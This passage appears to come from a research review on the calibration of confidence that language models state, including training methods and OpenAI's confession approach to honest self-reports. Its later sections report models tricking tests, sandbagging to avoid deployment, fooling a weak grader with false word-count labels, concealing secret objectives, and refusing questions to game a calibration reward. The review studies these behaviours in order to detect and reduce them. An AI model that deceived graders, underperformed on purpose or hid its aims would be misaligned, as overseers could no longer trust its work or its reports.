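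Removing the label may not remove a model's preference for its own answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models various answers without saying who wrote them. On questions the models had got wrong, they were 4.4 points more confident in their own wrong answer than in another model's. In the coding experiment, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for patches from another developer's model, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. Using a different model as the judge can therefore raise the confidence estimate as well as lower it.

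### Having a second pass review the reasoning

A fresh context can also include the reasoning behind the answer, so that a reviewer has something to criticise:

1. Save the question, the reasoning and the answer.
2. Give them to the same model or another one in a new session, without the first confidence figure.
3. Ask the reviewer to find flaws in the reasoning.
4. Ask it for the probability that the original answer is correct, and don't ask for a new answer.

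Mei and colleagues tried three versions of this review with o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A neutral prompt asked the reviewer to think about the reasoning, and a critical prompt asked it to identify flaws. The strictest version also asked for flaws but hid the first confidence figure. Averaged over the models and three difficult question sets, the ECE rose slightly with the neutral prompt and fell with both critical ones.

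The effect of critical review varied by model, which the average does not show. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most clearly on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence figures between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On one chemistry question, all three models first gave a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. When o3-mini looked for flaws, its confidence fell from 95% to 75%. Claude found no significant flaws in its reasoning and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

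The critical prompts may have lowered o3-mini's figures on right and wrong answers alike. Mei and colleagues did not test for this, but Kaddour and colleagues did when they asked reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. The search cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The next table shows how many percentage points lower the estimates were than in an ordinary review.

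| Model | Patches that worked | Patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the patch worked or not, so the search added no useful information. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates using known outcomes reduced the ECE to 0.01, far lower than with the bug search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches, as they should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

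A bug search can find real mistakes. An ordinary reviewer gave one small patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. A reviewer searching for bugs had given it a 25% chance after noticing that code elsewhere would drop the new information. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, then showed only its reasoning to a separate model. The separate model's confidence figures were about as reliable as DeepSeek's own, so a separate model can report confidence instead. But if a user's objections influenced the reasoning, they may also affect the separate model's confidence figures, so that model should see reasoning written before the user objected.

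### Asking about rival answers

A model may be confident in 1879 and also confident in 1881 when a tester asks about each date separately. This inconsistency provides another way to correct the figure:

1. Get the model's answer and a list of plausible alternatives.
2. In a separate call for each one, ask how likely it is to be correct.
3. Merge alternatives that mean the same thing, and remove any that could be true along with the original answer.
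4. Add up the figures. If the total is more than 100%, divide the original answer's figure by the total.

Suppose a model gives 90% to 1879, 60% to 1881 and 30% to 1878. Only one date can be right, but the figures add up to 180%. Dividing by this total gives a normalised confidence in 1879 of 0.90 / 1.80, or 50%. The model has to rate each date in a separate call, because if it sees all the candidates together, it can use simple arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the overconfidence.

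Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this procedure in a method called DINCo. They suggest that merely mentioning a claim makes a model more confident in it, especially when the model knows little about the subject. If this multiplies the confidence in every rival answer by roughly the same factor, dividing by the total removes the factor. Their formula is

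normalised confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c)),

where f is the confidence the model reports, c₀ is its original answer, and the sum runs over the alternatives. The weight u(c) is small if an alternative repeats others, and k(c) is small if it doesn't contradict the original answer. A small separate language model estimates both weights. Taking the maximum with 1 leaves the figure unchanged when the total is below 100%. DINCo then averages the normalised confidence with the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

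On trivia questions, normalisation cut Qwen3 8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full method cut it to 0.097. Confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.817 to 0.853 with normalisation and 0.879 with the full method. Removing duplicates was essential. Without the two weights, normalisation counted the same rival several times, which raised the ECE to 0.358.

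Those results use P(True). An ordinary user has to rely on a text-only version, which is weaker. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, text-only DINCo had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605. Self-consistency alone had a worse ECE (0.220) but a much better AUROC (0.750).

### How much depends on the wording

Asking separately also means using a different prompt, and confidence figures can change when only the prompt changes. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts. One was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The figures moved by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

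These changes moved 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold. If a company sent every answer below 80% to a human checker, whether four to nine of the 99 answers were checked would depend on which of the equivalent prompts it used. Claude Sonnet 5 ran with some randomness in its output, so part of its variation may be chance. DeepSeek Flash ran at the setting that minimises randomness and still had both the lowest and the highest rate.

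Comparisons between stated confidence and sequence likelihood also depend on the prompt used to calculate the likelihood. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then calculated the answer's sequence likelihood after different prompts. The average likelihood was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or likelihood had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

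That result is a reason for caution about using likelihood as a baseline. It isn't direct evidence against asking for confidence separately, because the stated figures never changed. Kim and Kang's test of answers from other sources is more relevant. On trivia questions, a correct answer got 11.4 points more confidence in the dataset's standard form than in another accepted form. Across all the datasets, correct answers got only 5.6 points more than plausible wrong ones. Rewording an answer before asking about it could therefore affect confidence more than whether the answer is right.

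Suggestions in the request can also shift a model's confidence even when it is asked for separately from the answer. Xu and colleagues asked models to play a role and estimate their scores without answering the questions. The models reported higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, although their accuracy hardly changed.

### A protocol that keeps pressure out of the figure

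Suppose a model has answered that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and the user has objected twice and suggested 1881. A tester who wants a confidence figure free of this pressure could combine the methods as follows:

1. Save the model's first answer and reasoning, and don't ask for confidence in that conversation. The evidence for this step is indirect. In earlier experiments, asking for confidence changed how models responded to pressure, and a previous estimate in the prompt influenced the next one.
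2. Separate the user's evidence from the user's pressure. Keep a quotation from a newspaper of the time, for example, and leave out "I think that's wrong". This follows from Bayes' rule but has no direct experimental support as a way to improve confidence figures.
3. Open a new conversation for each plausible date, here 1879, 1881 and 1878. In the user's message, give the question, any evidence and the date as "the proposed answer", then ask for the probability that it is correct. There is direct evidence that placing an answer in the user's message reduces overconfidence, while the evidence for a fresh context alone is mixed.
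4. Ask again for the probability that each date is wrong, subtract it from 100%, and average the two figures. There is direct evidence that wording changes the figures, but none that averaging two wordings solves the problem.
5. If the averages add up to more than 100%, divide each one by the total. There is direct evidence that this improves calibration, although the text-only version may rank answers poorly.
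6. If a mistake would be costly, ask a reviewer to find flaws in the reasoning from step 1 and then give its own probability. The direct evidence is mixed, since this helped some models and made Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse.
7. Try the same procedure on questions with known answers, including some where a user has pressed the model, and correct the figures accordingly. There is direct evidence that rescaling helps, but only from conversations without pressing.

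If step 4 gives 84% for 1879, 36% for 1881 and 30% for 1878, the total is 150%. Step 5 then gives 56%, 24% and 20%. Because 56% is below the 80% threshold, the tester should look up the date before relying on it.

The number and tone of the user's objections can't change these figures, because the new conversations don't include them. No experiment is needed to show this. The user can still influence which dates the tester asks about, though, and the figures may still be poorly calibrated. A model that easily changes its answers under pressure will give more wrong final answers, so a correction based on its first answers may leave the figures too high. The protocol also discards any information in how readily the model defends an answer.

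None of these studies measured stated confidence in a separate context while a user repeatedly pressed the model, and Kim and Kang list multi-turn conversations among the cases that still need testing. The closest experiment is the one with Gemma in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, where attributing the first answer to another model removed Gemma's preference for it. However, Gemma received only one piece of advice and did not state its confidence.

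Tran found that P(True) was low when Qwen2.5 7B adopted a user's false answer, which gives some reason to expect that asking for confidence separately would help. If larger models behave the same way and their stated confidence falls as sharply as P(True) did, a separate question might catch some answers that a model adopts only because a user insisted.

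## Can training make a stated number reliable?

Asking for confidence in a different way changes the prompt but not the model. If a model was never trained to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, a better prompt may not be enough, and developers may have to train it to do so.

### Why rewarding right answers doesn't teach doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a response also contains a confidence figure q, and its answer is right with probability p. Its average reward is

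p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The reward does not depend on q, the stated confidence, so a model gets the same reward whether it reports 99% or 20%. It gets no reward for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% of them correctly. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

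In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did on the six question sets the model had not trained on, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got many more questions right.

### A reward that favours the true probability

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It subtracts the squared error of the confidence figure from the usual reward:

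reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. Its average is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
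|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

The reward still favors accurate answers, because p² rises with p. If the model reports its chances correctly, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains the same reward in terms of a person who acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t. When they act, they gain 1 − t if the answer is right and lose t if it is wrong. The reward equals twice their average result over all values of t from 0 to 1, so training on it suits users with very different tolerances for risk.

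Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the squared-error part, a model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, the maximum. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the squared-error part, its accuracy fell to 0%.

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, creates a similar problem. Its penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the point for being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, correctly reported as 60%, then earns about −0.07 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0%. In a toy task with very uncertain outcomes, the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the squared-error version got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic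 version got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, so the flaw doesn't always cause trouble in practice.

### Training compared with asking

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the key paragraphs from 20,000 HotpotQA questions, so the text often lacked the answer. The model learned to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence figure, in that order. One rival method paired the model trained only on correctness with a separate classifier of the same size, which was trained to predict whether each answer was right.

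| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

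With the calibration reward, the model's stated confidence matched how often it was correct more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, it also separated them better than the classifier did. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, the ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward, but the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

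To separate the effect of training from the effect of prompting, the researchers also asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its doubts before giving a confidence figure, and told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip that analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis of doubts | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
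| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Asking for the analysis helped both models, but changing the reward helped far more. This is strong evidence that when a small model's stated numbers are uninformative, asking better questions is not enough to make them reliable.

Some newer models can state useful confidence figures without further training. When Meyer and colleagues asked two models for a figure with each answer to trivia questions, the figures separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among three further attempts did. The AUROCs were above 0.93 for the stated figures, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. The developers may already have trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that training is unnecessary.

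Training may mostly teach a model to report information it already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after calibration training and concludes that the information was present before training. Training changed how the late layers turned that information into a stated number, and the model then gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors. This fits the finding that small models contain better estimates of their accuracy than the ones they state.

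### Where the training falls short

The averages over the six other question sets hide large differences. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% right, the ECE was 0.34 with the calibration reward and 0.88 with the correctness reward. On CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, the calibration reward gave the worse ECE, 0.30 against 0.09. Damani and colleagues point out that the correctness reward's low error there was luck, since a model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated on easy questions.

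Even so, an ECE of 0.30 is a failure. If the errors on each set all went in one direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The trained model still shows the hard–easy effect.

Results also vary between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the calibration reward and 0.38 with the correctness reward. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that the calibration reward improved Llama 3.2 3B's calibration but left it less accurate than ordinary training did. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR had a lower ECE than a rival method on familiar kinds of question, but not on unfamiliar ones.

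Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why training can fail to spread the figures out. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model actually writes. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses reported confidence below 50%, and the figures bunched at a few high values even for wrong answers. They show that the push on each figure is

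push = probability of writing the figure × (its average reward − the overall average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "60%" in the remaining one. Training's push towards "60%" is then about 0.0012. It would be about 25 times as strong if the model wrote each figure half the time. A model that almost never expresses moderate confidence therefore learns to express it very slowly.

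Training Qwen3 8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more complete failure with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, Qwen3 14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Those runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked.

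Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model to state a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, each right response is labeled 80% and each wrong one 30%. The labels average 60%, which matches the success rate, but are higher for right responses than for wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for every label, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from right responses. With this preparation, five reinforcement-learning methods produced better calibration and ranking across 16 tests, with similar accuracy.

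### Training confidence that comes before the answer

A model trained with RLCR has to finish its answer before it gives a figure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, reverse the order with a method called CoCA. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each starting with a confidence figure. The share of right answers in the group serves as an estimate of the model's chance of success, and the two parts of each response get separate rewards:

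confidence reward = −(stated confidence − group's success rate)²

answer reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong.

If six of ten answers are right, a response that starts with 90% gets a confidence reward of −0.09, and one that starts with 60% gets zero, the maximum. The confidence reward affects only the figure's tokens, and the answer reward affects only the answer's tokens. A response that correctly reports 60% and then gives a wrong answer is therefore rewarded for its figure but not for its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, another method that separates the rewards, because the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict.

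Li and colleagues also tried training for accuracy first and then for confidence alone, but the model learned to refuse questions. Asked to find x so that two given vectors are parallel, it reported 0.3% confidence and replied that it needed more context. Refusing earned a high reward because the model had to predict the success rate of its own answers. If it never answers, that rate is zero, and a confidence figure near zero is almost exactly right. Damani and colleagues prevented the same collapse in their setup by applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence figure. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, although calibration was somewhat worse than with the combined reward.

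Separate rewards helped mainly on unfamiliar tasks. After training on mathematics, CoCA's ECE on programming tasks was 0.15, compared with 0.23 when a combined reward applied to the whole response. On mathematics, the combined reward did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.12 for CoCA. CoCA cut Qwen2.5 3B's original ECE from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on programming. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 47% of the programming tasks after CoCA training, compared with 57% after training on correctness alone.

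CoCA's main benefit is that the model gives its confidence figure early. The table shows how many tokens Qwen2.5 7B needed to produce a confidence figure, and how well those figures ranked its answers.

| Method | Tokens: mathematics | Programming | Factual | AUROC: mathematics | Programming | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 9,549 | 1,996 | 1,685 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
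| RLCR | 840 | 209 | 122 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CoCA | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

CoCA needs at least 92% fewer tokens than RLCR to produce a confidence figure. Most of that reduction disappears if the model then answers the question, so the method is most useful for deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model. Like other estimates made before an answer exists, the figure applies only to the question, not to a particular answer.

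### What a model learns about its own accuracy

After training, a model's stated confidence could match its accuracy because the model detects its own mistakes, or because it has learned which kinds of question it usually gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this on ten small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing any reasoning. The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict before answering the probability the model would give to the right option.

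Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, even on topics the researchers had left out of training. Part of the improvement may come from reading a probe instead of asking the models to state their confidence.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option:

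consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets all the probability.

Suppose a question offers four dates for the collapse of the Tay Bridge, and a model gives 97% probability to one date and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever date it favours, so a confidence figure based on consistency would be equally high whether the model was right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.97 if it favours 1879, the correct date, and 0.01 if it favours 1881.

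Trained confidence tracked the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy on questions unlike the training data. For Qwen3.5 9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on science and medicine questions.

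Yax and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model can use how concentrated its probabilities are as a signal on any question, so this signal transfers easily, and the models learned it early in training. But a model's probabilities can be as concentrated on a false answer as on a true one, so they don't reveal this kind of mistake. To detect it, the model must have learned from past results that it tends to fail on such questions, and what it learned applies only to similar ones.

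The study covers neither written reasoning nor figures stated in words, so it doesn't prove that RLCR and CoCA have the same limit. It does suggest testing them more strictly by measuring confidence on unfamiliar questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, because a good average ECE could hide a failure on those questions.

### Does trained calibration survive pressing?

Nobody has shown that training keeps a stated number reliable over several turns of conversation. Damani and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yax and colleagues all tested single questions with no follow-up turns, and Li and colleagues list dialogue among the areas their evaluation does not fully capture. The closest evidence comes from calibrators that estimate confidence from outside the conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared one of these, MTCal, with other methods. From the first turn to the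 second, the other methods' expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 3 to 10 points on average, depending on the model, while MTCal's did not rise. However, MTCal does not change the number the model states.

Training may not keep a stated number reliable under pressure. When Damani and colleagues collected several different answers to the same question, the trained model's confidence in them added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on less familiar questions. A model that would report high confidence in both 1879 and 1881 can switch dates under pressure without changing its stated confidence. A user's objection also makes the conversation less like the single questions used in training. If trained confidence then depends on how consistently the model gives an answer, a model that has firmly adopted the user's wrong date would report high confidence in it.

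Training could also make a stated number less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration got worse, but not by a statistically significant amount, so a short run of such training may do little damage.

Developers could apply the calibration reward to conversations without changing the formula. They would have a simulated user object to some of the model's answers, then score its final answer and final stated confidence. This should discourage giving in to objections as well as overclaiming. If 1879 has a 70% chance of being right and 1881 has a 20% chance, keeping 1879 and reporting 70% earns an average reward of 0.49, while switching to 1881 and reporting 20% earns 0.04.

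The result would depend on how the simulated user behaves. If the user objects at random, the model should learn to ignore objections. If the user objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones, the model should learn to lower its stated confidence after an objection. A model trained with one kind of user would be miscalibrated with the other, so a convincing test would need users who object for different reasons than the users in training did.

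## Can separately rewarded caveats be trusted?

A caveat states what may be wrong, unchecked or missing in an answer, which a confidence number can't do even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model writes a short history of the Tay Bridge and reports 60% confidence in it. The doubtful part might be the date, the death toll or a source the model never opened, so without a caveat to show where to look, the user has to check everything.

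Developers could train models to put caveats in their answers, but ordinary reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. OpenAI has tried asking for the caveats in a second output, called a confession, and rewarding that output only for honesty.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

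1. The model answers the user in the ordinary way.
2. A system message asks it for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and aims that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It judges whether it met each of them, then lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate reward model scores the report for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

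In one published example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although it had noted in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as failed, but someone who read only the letter would have believed the labels.

According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but training rewarded only its confession.

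### Why the two rewards are separate

Suppose a model writes code that passes a set of tests by a trick, and a grader has a 50% chance of missing the trick. If the grader gives one score to the code and the report together, an admission reveals the trick and costs the model its reward for the code. A bonus of 0.3 for admitting a flaw wouldn't make up for the loss:

| What the model reports | One shared reward | Separate reward for the code | Separate reward for the report |
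|---|---|---|---|
| "I met every instruction." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I tricked the tests." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With separate rewards, the code earns 0.5 on average regardless of the report. The false report also earns 0.5 on average because the judge believes it half the time. Under the table's assumptions, the judge always accepts a true admission.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They don't assume that the judge of the report is hard to fool. Let a be the chance that it accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a denial. Admitting the flaw pays better whenever

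a > d.

They expect this to hold for obvious cheating because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge then has only one claim to check. A denial is harder to support with evidence.

The report's reward also has to be kept from affecting the answer. Otherwise, the model could learn to fail in ways that are easy to confess. CoCA separates the rewards for an answer and a confidence figure for a similar reason.

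### How often failures went unreported

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all answers. This figure understates how often confessions fail, because it includes answers with nothing to confess. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It* gives the average confession rate for bad behaviour as about 74%, so roughly a quarter of failures went unreported.

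The two figures are compatible if about 17% of answers contained a failure, since 26% of 17% is 4.4%. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over different tests. If it is right, and the model never confessed to a failure that hadn't happened, a report without admissions would reduce the chance of a failure from 17% to 5%. If half the answers contained failures, the chance after such a report would still be about 21%. A report without admissions is therefore useful evidence, but how far a user can rely on it depends on how often the model fails at that kind of task.

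These rates also don't measure calibration. A report can correctly list the date of the Tay Bridge collapse as uncertain without showing whether the chance of an error is 5% or 50%. OpenAI's announcement gives the share of confessions that were accurate, but not the calibration error of the doubts they express.

OpenAI found that confessions usually failed because instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it also means that confessions are most likely to miss honest factual mistakes, such as a wrong date.

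#### The January 2026 results

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, since even the untrained model rarely claimed a failure. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an objective as a result, while the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

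Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying not to exceed the threshold. Confessions may therefore be more reliable about what a model did than about why it did it.

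The researchers also compared how well a second model could monitor the first using its confessions or its written reasoning. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. The model confesses by answering a fixed set of questions, so a confession can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions also work with models that write no reasoning before they answer.

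### Honesty or thoroughness?

Confession training may make reports more thorough without making the model more honest. Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic also studies honesty training, thinks this is the more likely explanation of OpenAI's results. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and neither OpenAI's tests nor its training tasks clearly gave it a reason to lie in a confession. When the OpenAI researchers examined the missed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions before or after training, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from a reduction in lying.

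The OpenAI researchers accept that greater thoroughness may explain the gain, but don't rule out greater honesty. The judge that scored the tests used different instructions from the judge in training, so the model probably hadn't just learned one grader's preferences. However, confessions to things that hadn't happened also became slightly more common on some tests, so part of the gain may come from the model confessing more readily.

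The newsletter is more positive and reports that the trained model was much more likely than the default to confess. But its chart compares what the model volunteered in its answer with what it admitted in its confession afterwards. That difference shows the benefit of asking for a report, and an untrained model might provide such a report too.

OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge is better evidence for the training. The researchers scored both answers and confessions with a model that was bad at counting words. The model being trained got better at fooling this judge with its answers, using labels like those in the letter. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. But the researchers didn't run the same training without rewarding confessions. They expect that confession accuracy would have stayed flat without the reward, while Marks weakly expects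 that it would have improved anyway as the model learned to fool the judge.

An independent experimenter repeated the word-count test on a small scale, asking Qwen3 8B for five-sentence paragraphs. Fewer than one paragraph in eight met the word counts at any stage of training, but the confessions became more honest. They stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who likes confident answers or included a warning that failed answers would count against the model. An explicit order to claim full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3%. A program counted the words and rewarded the confessions accordingly, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

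### Training a model to admit errors when asked

Other researchers have trained models to admit errors in an ordinary reply. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the model answered a factual question, a user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. Half of the original answers were false.

They tested the model on long tasks in which its instructions gave it a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep that aim confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted (recall) and the share of its admissions that were true (precision):

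F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The original GPT-4.1 never reported a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. The trained model had an F1 of 0.98 and reported a hidden objective it didn't have at most 1% of the time. In longer questioning, it reported 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

This is a large effect from a small amount of training on a very different task, and it appeared where the untrained model lied. But the secret aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read. Admitting it also meant disobeying those instructions. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore come from weaker obedience, though Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

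The training worked much less well when the model learned only the honest second reply, not the false first answer. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and longer questioning recovered no details on any task. GPT-4.1 already judged its answers correctly 99% of the time before training, so it had little to learn from the second reply alone. Marks concludes more generally that self-report training improves honesty only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

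Anthropic researchers tested similar methods in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Training on self-reports raised the average honesty rate across five kinds of test from 27% to 52%, and general honesty training raised it to 65%. The researchers also tried to create a special format in which the model would stay honest even when its ordinary replies were not, an idea similar to confessions. None of these attempts did better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking for an honest reply in that format.

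A separate honest output may still be possible. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a second, honest persona stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on after the model has answered. The persona detected hidden misbehaviour with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had trained to conceal it. The benchmark's rules were fictional, so an outside reviewer could not have recognised the violations from general knowledge. However, the test covered concealed habits, and an adapter that exposes those may not catch a wrong date that the model treats as correct.

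### When the model doesn't know it is wrong

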